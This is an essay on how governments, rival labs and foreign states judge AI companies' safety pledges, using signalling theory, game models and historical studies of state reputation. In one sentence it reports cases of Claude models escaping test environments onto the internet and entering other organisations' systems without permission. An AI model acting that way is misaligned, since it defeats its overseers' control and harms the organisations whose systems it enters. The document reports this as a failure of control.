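# How governments and rivals judge whether AI company leaders' safety commitments are credible

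## Who makes safety pledges, who judges them, and what they look for

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publicly promise to test a model before they release it, to let outsiders examine it, or to hold it back if the risks look too large. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic earns money by selling access to its models, so a pause costs it revenue, and more so if competitors keep releasing theirs. Governments, competing companies and foreign states have to judge whether a company will keep such a promise when customers start to leave or a rival pulls ahead, and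 they have to do so without being able to read anyone's intentions.

A pledge, or commitment, is a public statement by a company or its leader that it will or will not do something for safety's sake. Its credibility is the probability an observer gives to the company keeping it when doing so would hurt the company. Suppose an official is certain that a company will keep a pledge to delay a launch for extra tests when no competitor is close, but puts the chance at 30% if a competitor is about to launch first. For that official, the pledge's credibility is 30%, and repeated delays when no competitor is close should not by themselves raise it much. Another official may give the same pledge a different probability. Observers base their estimates partly on reputation, which is what they expect of an actor because of its past behavior.

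### The main pledges since 2023

- July 2023, the White House commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies would attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, partly with outside experts (the industry calls this red-teaming); work toward sharing information about risks; guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft; reward outsiders who report flaws; develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images; publish reports on what their models can and cannot do; study risks to society; and build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.
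- September 2023, a second White House round. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made much the same promises. Officials described them, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), as a bridge to government action.
- From September 2023, frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to safeguards it says it will apply. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted 11 other companies that had since adopted something similar.
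- May 2024, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At a summit in South Korea 16 organisations agreed to publish such a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
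- September 2026, the White House accord. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported.

The wording of a pledge determines how much outsiders can hold a signatory to. The July 2023 promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company had not promised to red-team a new model weaker than GPT-4. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the September round instead compared new models with the signatory's own best model, which brought in companies well behind the leaders. They also found that the text gave no test for whether a company had done enough,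 so to grade the signatories they had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators.

The Seoul text also contains a much stronger commitment, which is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company cannot keep risks below its thresholds. But the company decides where the threshold lies (with input from its government "as appropriate"), whether a model has reached it, and whether the safeguards suffice. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but this has turned out to be hard. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had clearly approached some of its thresholds but that its own staff remained unsure whether the models had passed them. Outsiders can easily check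 whether a company published its framework by the promised date, but checking the promise to stop would require agreement on measurements that the developers themselves find ambiguous.

Company frameworks also differ in how firmly they word their commitments. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI wrote that it would pause training of a model with "critical" capabilities, while Google DeepMind wrote that it might put development on hold.

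### Who can take a pledge back

A chief executive can withdraw a personal statement at any time without anyone's approval, and a successor has no duty to honour it. Amodei's essay is a personal statement, although it reported a company decision.

Changing a company policy takes more steps, but the steps are internal. When Anthropic introduced its policy in September 2023, it said that changes needed the approval of its board after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company's management. Anthropic has changed the policy often since then, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. An April 2026 revision gave the trust the power to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This power is a real check on management, but the company can revise the policy that grants it. Zvi Mowshowitz,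 a blogger who writes as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy is a plan and not a set of commitments, and that everything in it depends on trust.

Any signatory to a joint pledge can withdraw, but it cannot release the others. The pledge can also lose force without anyone revoking it. The companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that the outlet asked all 16 signatories (Apple had joined in July 2024) after the 2024 election whether they would stick to the commitments, and only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The new administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody revoked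 the voluntary commitments.

Unlike a voluntary pledge, a legal duty stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These laws grew partly out of companies' voluntary policies, which still exist alongside them. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its statutory obligations. A company can therefore weaken its voluntary policy without changing its legal duties, so observers need to know which document contains a given commitment.

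### Who judges, and what each has to decide

A government chooses between relying on a pledge and passing a law. If it trusts a company wrongly, it has no legal power when it needs it. If it legislates, it may bind companies to rules that new technology soon makes outdated. Both worries came up around the Seoul summit. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* quoted Alec Christie, a lawyer at Clyde & Co, who said that regulation could be outdated as soon as it came into force. It also quoted researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who wanted regulators to have the power to block unsafe releases. For *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements spoke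 for themselves. The Biden administration had called its own 2023 commitments only a first step toward binding obligations, so it was openly relying on the companies' word in the interim.

A competing company has to decide whether to match another's restraint. If it slows down and the others do not, it loses ground and the overall danger may hardly fall. An Anthropic executive gave this as a reason for dropping the company's promise to pause, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's policy also makes its safeguards depend on what rivals do. From its second version, the policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Since version 3.0, as Williams and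 Freund explain, the company starts from a lower level of safeguards and adds stronger ones if others do so or if it has a clear lead. Under such terms, a company that expects its rivals to break their word can end up writing a weaker policy, which gives those rivals a reason to doubt it in turn.

A foreign state deciding whether to negotiate must judge both the company and the company's government. Twenty-seven nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Those thresholds will do little for any of them unless companies in the other countries respect them. A foreign state also has less information than the company's home government. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including OpenAI from the United States and Zhipu.ai from China, promised to give "trusted actors"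 such as their home governments details too sensitive to publish. AGORA's copy of the text defines a home government as that of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. The US government can therefore expect such details from OpenAI and the Chinese government from Zhipu.ai, but neither has the same claim on the other country's company.

### What the judges look for

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important to the one who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. Trust requires more than predictability. Employees can predict that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will do so again, and they keep bad news from him for that reason. Trust also differs from cooperation, since people cooperate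 even with those they distrust when someone stands ready to punish a betrayal. A government that can fine a company for breaking a rule therefore needs less trust in the company than a government that has only the company's word.

The three scholars drew on earlier studies to identify three characteristics that make a party trustworthy: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability, or competence, is skill within a particular domain. A company may sincerely make a promise but lack the ability to keep it. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the strongest safeguards in its earlier policy might be impossible for one company to put in place, and cited a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Companies can also fail at ordinary control of their models. Infosecurity Magazine counted four cases, reported by Anthropic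 itself, in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

Integrity means that the party holds to principles the observer finds acceptable, and that its actions match its words. The worry here is that a company able to keep its promise will change its mind. Competence was not the issue when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, because any developer can stop releasing models. The company argued that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting at Anthropic, maintained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy, but conceded that it had been easy to take the promise as binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. thezvi holds that the company broke promises on which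 people had relied in important decisions. They disagree mainly about what the company had promised, and an observer's verdict on its integrity depends on that. The pause on releases in November 2026 came nine months after Anthropic gave up its standing promise to pause. Observers can take it as a sign of good faith, or as a voluntary choice that the company may reverse just as freely.

Benevolence is the wish to do good to the other party apart from any profit. A lack of it is the hardest failing to detect, because a company that cares and one that acts only for profit behave alike as long as keeping the promise is profitable. Anthropic's current policy commits the company to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards where these are more effective, if it can do so at comparable cost. Williams and Freund welcome the clause as support for a race to the top, and it may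 well have that effect. But an observer can't tell from it what the company would do if the better safeguard cost far more.

Mayer and colleagues argued that the three characteristics can vary independently and that a lack of any one can undermine trust. They also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the parties know much about each other's goodwill. They left these propositions for later research to test, and their model concerned one person's trust in another inside an organisation. It fits a ministry's trust in a company only loosely, especially on benevolence. Their example of benevolence was a mentor's attachment to a protégé, and a foreign government can hardly expect anything like that from a company. Separating the three characteristics is still useful because doubts about each call for different remedies. Technical evidence can settle a doubt about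 competence, while an observer who doubts a company's integrity has to look at its record. A doubt about benevolence is a reason to change what the company gains or loses by keeping its word.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well outsiders make these judgements. Signalling theory, the branch of game theory that studies what one party can learn from another's sacrifices, can show which pledges an insincere company would lose too much by copying, though not whether real officials reason that way. Historical studies of states show whether leaders facing high stakes relied on an adversary's past conduct, but relations between states only partly resemble the AI industry. Experiments can isolate what makes people believe a promise, but the participants usually never have to act on one. Audits compare promises with conduct, but mostly through what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues,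 who found an average score of 53% on the 2023 commitments, gave a zero both when a company had broken a promise and when it had disclosed nothing about it. The responses of governments and rivals to actual pledges can be observed, though their motives remain open to dispute. Outside inspection can establish whether a safeguard exists and works on the day of the visit, but whether it is still there a year later depends on the company or the law.

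## Theory of when a promise carries information

A safety pledge gives a government or a rival information only if a company that did not mean it would have been less likely to make it. Signalling theory divides senders into types that outsiders cannot tell apart. Here the types are committed labs, which would usually keep a safety pledge even at a loss to themselves, and opportunists, which would usually drop it in that situation. Both can publish the same pledge.

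### What free statements can convey

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up the same amount by making it, usually nothing, whether or not they mean it. Such a statement can still inform a listener whose interests match the speaker's. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) begins with an example in which one person has seen how a coin landed and another has not. If both gain when the second person guesses correctly, they will settle on signals for heads and tails by trial and error, even if they start without a common language.

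Free messages convey less when the sender's and receiver's interests diverge. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled how much less in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an expert privately observes some quantity and sends a free message about it to a decision-maker, who then acts. Their standard example also applies to an AI company and a regulator. Suppose the danger of a new model is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the company wants them 0.1 less strict. The regulator cannot believe a precise figure, because the company would understate it, but it can believe a report of only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator then sets the strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.85 or 0.35. A company whose model is exactly at 0.7 would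 like 0.6, which is equally far from both. If the danger is below 0.7, the company prefers 0.35, and if it is above 0.7, the company prefers 0.85, so it has no reason to lie. Once the strictness the two sides want differs by 0.25 or more, no free message conveys anything.

In this example the company's warning covers a narrower range than its reassurance, so the regulator learns more from the warning. This depends on the company wanting lighter rules than the regulator does. If alarming news about a model also helps to sell it, the regulator has to discount warnings as well.

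A pledge is harder to believe than a report on a model, because it concerns what the company will do later. A company that hopes to avoid regulation gains from promising caution whether or not it intends to be cautious, so sincere and insincere companies will both promise it. Rosenstock makes a similar point about the ethical principles that AI developers publish. These may be useless as a guide to how a company will behave even if the people who drafted them did not mean to deceive anyone.

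### How far one act should move an observer

Suppose a regulator assigns a hypothetical 0.4 probability to a lab being committed to safety. If committed and uncommitted labs alike sign a joint pledge, the lab's signature doesn't help the regulator tell which type it is, so the regulator's estimate stays at 0.4.

Now suppose that labs can also do something harder, such as holding back a finished model, and that committed labs do it with probability 0.9 and opportunists with probability 0.3. Out of 100 labs, 40 are committed and 36 of those hold a model back, as do 18 of the 60 opportunists. A regulator who sees a lab hold a model back should therefore put the chance that it is committed at 36/54, or two thirds. If a lab does not hold one back, the chance is 4/46, or just under 9%.

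How much an act should change an observer's belief about a lab depends only on the ratio between the probability that a committed lab would perform it and the probability that an opportunist would. If nine in ten labs of each type perform an act, seeing it reveals nothing about which type a lab is, however much good the act does. If 9% of committed labs and 3% of opportunists perform an act, an observer who sees it should raise the estimated probability that the lab is committed to two thirds, as before, even though the act is rare.

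The credibility of a lab's pledge depends on both the probability that the lab is committed and how often each type of lab keeps its pledges. If committed labs keep 90% of their pledges when keeping them is expensive, opportunists keep 20%, and the probability that the lab is committed is 0.4, the joint pledge has a credibility of 0.48 (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2). After the lab has held a model back, its pledge has a credibility of 0.67.

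### Four kinds of cost

An observer therefore wants acts that an opportunist would avoid. The economist Michael Spence described one kind in 1973, in a model of hiring that *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises. An employer cannot see how able applicants are, but it can offer a higher wage to those with a certain level of education. If education is sufficiently more costly for less able applicants, only the more able will find it worth acquiring, so the employer can tell the two groups apart. This works even if education makes nobody more productive, because it depends on the difference in cost. Similarly, an observer cannot distinguish sincere AI companies from opportunistic ones by an expense that is equally burdensome to both and brings them the same reward.

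Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up options, because others will believe a promise that the negotiator cannot back out of.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares two ways a state's leader can send a credible signal. A leader can tie hands by making a commitment in public, so that domestic audiences will impose a penalty, called an audience cost, if the leader backs down. Or a leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion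 in Interstate Crises*, offers a possible reason. Mobilisation costs money and also improves the odds of winning, so it sinks costs and ties hands at once. In a model that includes both effects, leaders sometimes bluff.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types of signal differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. These two differences allow four combinations, and Quek named the two that Fearon's types don't cover. Installment costs come later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's soil. Reducible costs are incurred at once, but the sender can recover some of them by following through. For example, a state that builds bomb shelters pays for them now, but the shelters reduce its losses if it goes to war as threatened.

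| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the final cost depend on keeping the promise? | Example for an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the company pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to test every model before release |
| Sunk cost | Up front | No | Sales already lost to a delayed launch |
| Installment cost | Later | No | A contract for years of outside monitoring that the company cannot cancel |
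| Reducible cost | Up front | Yes, the company recovers money if it keeps the promise | A deposit that a third party returns if the company complies |

Fearon and Quek were mainly thinking of threats, where following through means fighting. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) reverse the scheme for promises to hold back, so the sender recovers a reducible cost by holding back and incurs the tied-hands penalty by going ahead.

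### The costs behind actual AI pledges

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They classed public commitments to test models as tying hands and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Their installment costs included tools that account for the chips in data centres and continuing verification of AI systems. Their reducible costs included investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

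Interpretability spending is an imperfect example of a reducible cost, because a company can earn the money back by selling a more dependable product, whether or not it keeps any safety promise. The spending counts as a reducible cost only to the extent that the return depends on keeping the promise. Much security spending has the same weakness as a signal. Guarding model weights protects the public from theft, but it also protects the company's own property, so an opportunist would do it too.

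Nearly all company pledges since 2023 work by tying hands, if they work at all. These include the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the frontier safety frameworks. The signatories gave up almost nothing by signing, and they face mainly embarrassment, and perhaps the loss of some staff or customers, if observers catch them in a breach. The White House accord of September 2026 ties hands only weakly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties, does not require the companies to publish audit results, and contains nothing about how fast they may develop.

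The right to revise a policy weakens a commitment further, because a company that may rewrite a rule just before it binds can avoid a formal breach. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the bar for changing rules in response to a pending event should be much higher than it is, and that a company must be willing to make some real sacrifices to keep a rule even when it has come to think the rule foolish. In signalling terms this is right, because a rule that the company keeps only while it agrees with it gives no information beyond the company's current opinion. However, a company that can't revise a bad rule may have to put its safety effort in the wrong place.

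Promises to spend money over time, such as the 2023 promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, look like installment costs. Quek distinguishes installments the sender cannot escape from those it may stop paying, and says the second kind may need to be backed by a tied-hands penalty. A company can close a reward scheme, so outsiders should treat the future payments as one more promise. None of the pledges described so far includes a deposit that the company would forfeit.

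Imbrie, Daniels and Toner examined Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a product of similar ability. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and concluded that the delay made Anthropic's safety commitments more believable. They contrasted the delay with the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, which described the model's risks and the company's tests. They judged that the card did less for OpenAI's reputation because the earlier release of ChatGPT overshadowed it.

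The delay was a stronger signal than a statement would have been, but "installment cost" describes it only in part. The revenue already lost was a sunk cost, but Anthropic could have avoided further losses by ending the delay on any day. Partway through, an observer could therefore learn that Anthropic had been willing to give up that much revenue, but nothing bound the company to give up more. The same applies to its pause on general releases in November 2026, where each further week adds to the evidence.

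### When a penalty keeps opportunists out

Tying hands can separate the two types if the penalty is large enough and likely enough. In the invented example, suppose a lab gains 10 if observers believe its pledge and loses 15 if they catch it in a breach. Committed labs break a pledge with probability 0.1 and opportunists with probability 0.8. If observers catch every breach, a committed lab expects to lose 1.5, for a net gain of 8.5. An opportunist expects to lose 12, more than the 10 it would gain, so it does not pledge. Only committed labs then pledge, so a pledge reveals the lab's type, and its credibility rises to 0.9.

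If observers catch only half of all breaches, the opportunist's expected loss falls to 6 and it pledges too. Observers must catch more than 10/12 of breaches, or about 83%, to keep it from pledging. A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection. If observers catch half of breaches, a penalty above 25 would deter the opportunist, and a committed lab would lose little more than 1.25 on average.

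When observers know that many breaches go undetected, they stop believing every pledge, so a pledge is worth less to the lab that makes it. Suppose a pledge is worth 10 times the probability observers assign to the lab being committed, and that this probability starts at 0.4. If half of breaches are caught, so that opportunistic labs expect to lose 6 by breaking a pledge, they will keep signing until a pledge is worth only 6, which happens when about 44% of opportunists have signed. A pledge should then raise the observers' probability to no more than 0.6. Committed labs also lose because observers believe them less, so they have a selfish reason to want outside audits and protected whistleblowers.

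Catching a breach also requires agreement about what the company promised. In the online discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call*, for example, some participants held that Anthropic had privately assured people it would not meaningfully advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and that its model Claude 3 Opus then advanced it. Others were unsure what the company had said and whether the model counted as an advance. An audience can hardly penalize a company for breaking a private assurance that has no agreed text, because it cannot tell whether a penalty is warranted.

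The audience must also want to punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to gain. Similarly, if an AI company promises regulators a delay and then launches early, its investors may profit, and they could be more inclined to punish a chief executive who keeps the promise than one who breaks it. Staff who joined because of the company's safety policy may react the other way. How much a broken pledge hurts the company therefore depends on which audience it most needs.

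Penalties also weaken over time. Patell and Guest describe two difficulties for states that also apply to companies. A penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial once a far more capable AI system has raised the rewards of going ahead. The sender's intentions may also change, because new people take over or the same people come to want different things. In the example, a penalty of 15 no longer deters, even with perfect detection, if a pledge becomes worth 30. Observers who correctly identified a committed lab in 2026 may face a different board in 2028.

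### When the observer is a rival

A competitor also has to judge whether the other lab will keep its pledge, because its own best move depends on it. The table again uses invented payoffs, and shows what the first of two labs receives. The second lab's payoffs mirror these.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The lab holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The lab races | 3 | 2 |

If the lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Both labs prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, but each will race if it doubts the other enough. A believable pledge can therefore change the outcome. In the earlier example, the joint pledge had a credibility of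 0.48, too low to stop a rival from racing. When the lab also held back a finished model, the pledge's credibility rose to 2/3, just enough for the rival to hold back.

If racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from racing is 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* from restraint for every possible belief. Each lab would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so both get 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which even a fully credible pledge by one lab does not change the other's choice.

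In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the AI industry as a prisoner's dilemma. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories acknowledged that competition prevents any lab from slowing alone. That could be true in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a lab that slows alone gets a payoff of 0 in both. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were sure that the others had slowed. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts, so which game the labs are in may depend on the pledge.

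Political scientist Andrew Kydd built his theory of reassurance on this uncertainty. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he treats trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state that would return cooperation may still arm if it fears that its rival would exploit it. It can reassure the rival with a gesture that an exploiter would refuse to make because it would lose too much, but the gesture must not be so risky that a trustworthy state would also refuse.

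The payoffs above show why such gestures are hard to find. If the rival believes a trustworthy lab, both hold back and the lab gets 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2. If the rival believes an exploiter, the exploiter races alone and gets 5 instead of 2, a gain of 3. A flat up-front cost of 2.5 would therefore deter the trustworthy lab but not the exploiter. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about sunk costs between states, where an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from calming its adversaries. They find installment costs no better. To reassure a rival, a sacrifice has to hurt an exploiter more than a trustworthy lab, for example by removing computing power that a lab would need only if it meant to race.

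A penalty for cheating can give a lab a reason to keep its promise without revealing whether it is an exploiter. If a lab expects to lose 2 for breaking its pledge and racing alone, its payoff from doing so falls from 5 to 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes the assurance game. An exploiter would then keep its word out of self-interest if it thought its rival was likely enough to do the same. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models agreements of this type. In its model, developers choose whether to commit, the commitment takes effect only if all parties agree, and either the other developer or an outside institution can punish a breach.

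Formal models differ on which game the real payoffs produce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers each earn 2 per round and two safe ones each earn only 1, so joint restraint gains them nothing in a single round. Over the whole race, however, unsafe developers risk losing everything. Two safe developers expect 59 in total, while two unsafe developers expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so joint safety has the higher expected payoff once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

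*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is stable when this risk is low, lasting joint restraint from an even start is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between, where the firms' expectations of each other can decide which occurs. A credible pledge would help most in this middle range. The firms can see and respond to each other's progress. In a version of the model where new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, restraint is harder to sustain because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

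High risk can also undermine the threat of retaliation that holds an agreement together. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), cooperating through a 36-month pause carries a 2.3% risk of catastrophe, while racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. At those odds, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so a rival can cheat without fear of retaliation, and no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. Cooperation then holds until month 10.4, given the scenario's baseline cost of monitoring. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold at all. These results depend on assumed payoffs and risks that nobody has measured, so they can't show which game the AI companies are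 playing.

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage expects companies and militaries to cut corners on safety if they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing so. He thinks a convincing signal should make outsiders confident that the developer won't cause or enable a catastrophe by accident, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it plans no deliberate harm. Outsiders should also be able to see a change of plan early enough to react, which a single costly act cannot guarantee.

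### How outsiders misjudge the cost

An act that looks like a sacrifice may be profitable. In the penalty example with perfect detection, an opportunist stayed silent because it would gain 10 from a pledge and lose 12. If the pledge also brings in 5 from extra sales, the opportunist gains 3 overall and signs.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how hard it can be to weigh what a company gives up by acting cautiously against what it gains. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release and gave access only to selected technology partners. It also published a 244-page system card for the model, which internal documents described as its most capable yet. Anthropic gave up general sales, but it also signalled to customers and investors that it had built something exceptional.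 An opportunistic company might have done the same, so the restricted release is less useful for distinguishing a committed lab from an opportunist. It is not evidence that Anthropic was insincere, since a committed lab would also welcome the publicity.

Calls for regulation raise a similar doubt. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits. A leading company that asks for limits on everyone gives up less than one that slows down alone.

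Even when a cost is real, outsiders may not know its size. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports his claim that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by holding Claude back. He is in a good position to know, but he also benefits if people believe it. An outsider might wonder whether the product was ready or whether the company had the computing power to serve it. In the earlier example, suppose the regulator thinks there is an even chance that circumstances would have forced any lab to delay. Opportunists then delay with probability 0.65 instead of 0.3, and committed labs with 0.95 instead of 0.9. A delay now raises the regulator's belief that the lab is committed from 0.4 to only about 0.49.

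Some signals are convincing even though they take little to send, because an insincere sender cannot produce them. Rosenstock discusses the high leaps of gazelles that have seen a predator. A leap uses energy, but a gazelle needs that strength anyway to escape. Similarly, a company with working safeguards can let outsiders try to break them at modest cost, while a company with poor safeguards would fail the test. Such tests show more about a company's competence than its intentions. Brundage also points out that AI systems have too many uses for any test to cover them all, and that the information needed to convince outsiders may expose trade secrets or weaken security.

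Finally, different audiences can draw opposite conclusions from the same act. A regulator may see a delayed launch as restraint, while a competitor learns that a powerful model exists and that there is still time to beat it to market. Toner was on OpenAI's board when she and her colleagues published their analysis of Claude's delay, which viewed Anthropic's conduct favourably. Fortune (2024) reported her account that the paper enraged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

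## Historical studies of how states judge each other's word

In signalling theory, observers track a sender's actions and revise a probability after each one. Political scientists have searched government archives for evidence that leaders do this. Most studied reputation for resolve, meaning what others believe about a state's willingness to risk war to get what it wants. They disagree about whether such reputations form.

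The traditional view, which dates from the Cold War, is that a state that backs down once weakens all its commitments, including those to other countries over other matters. Schelling argued that if the United States failed to answer a Soviet probe in one part of the world, it would invite bolder ones elsewhere, and President Truman defended the intervention in Korea on the same grounds. By the same logic, an AI company that broke a promise to label synthetic images would become harder to believe when it promised to halt a dangerous training run.

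### The case against reputation

Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, drew on attribution theory, which studies how people explain one another's behaviour. An observer can attribute an act to the actor's character or to the circumstances, but can infer much about how the actor will behave in other circumstances only if the cause was character. Mercer argued that leaders tend to cite circumstances when an adversary does something they welcome, and character when it does something they dislike. He concluded that an adversary can earn a reputation for resolve but not for weakness, because leaders who see it stand firm decide that it is determined, while those who see it back down credit the situation and don't expect it to back down again.

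Mercer examined three crises from the decade before the First World War: the First Moroccan Crisis, the Bosnian crisis and the Agadir crisis. He concluded that retreats do not give a state a reputation for weakness among its adversaries, and that reputation is not worth fighting for. On the traditional view, Russia's opponents should have expected it to give way again after it yielded to German pressure in the Bosnian crisis and accepted Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia-Herzegovina. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation*, which examines how militant Islamists saw American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world from the 1980s onward, goes further and argues that a hostile enough observer will discount even firm conduct.

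If Mercer is right, AI labs will find it particularly hard to convince rivals that they will keep promises of restraint, because holding back earns them little credit. Rivals welcome a delay, so they will tend to attribute it to unfinished software or a shortage of chips. But they resent an early launch and will tend to blame it on the lab's ambition.

*What causes credibility?* (2001), by Daryl Press, compares two hypotheses about how leaders judge an adversary's threat during a crisis. Leaders might consider whether the adversary carried out its earlier threats, or whether it has the power to carry out the present one and enough at stake to want to. Press tested both hypotheses on American and British records of the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union kept making threats and then backing down, so its credibility should have fallen if Western leaders judged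 it by its record. Press found that its credibility rose, as the hypothesis about power and interests predicted. American and British officials worried constantly about their own reputations but did not judge Soviet threats by past Soviet behaviour.

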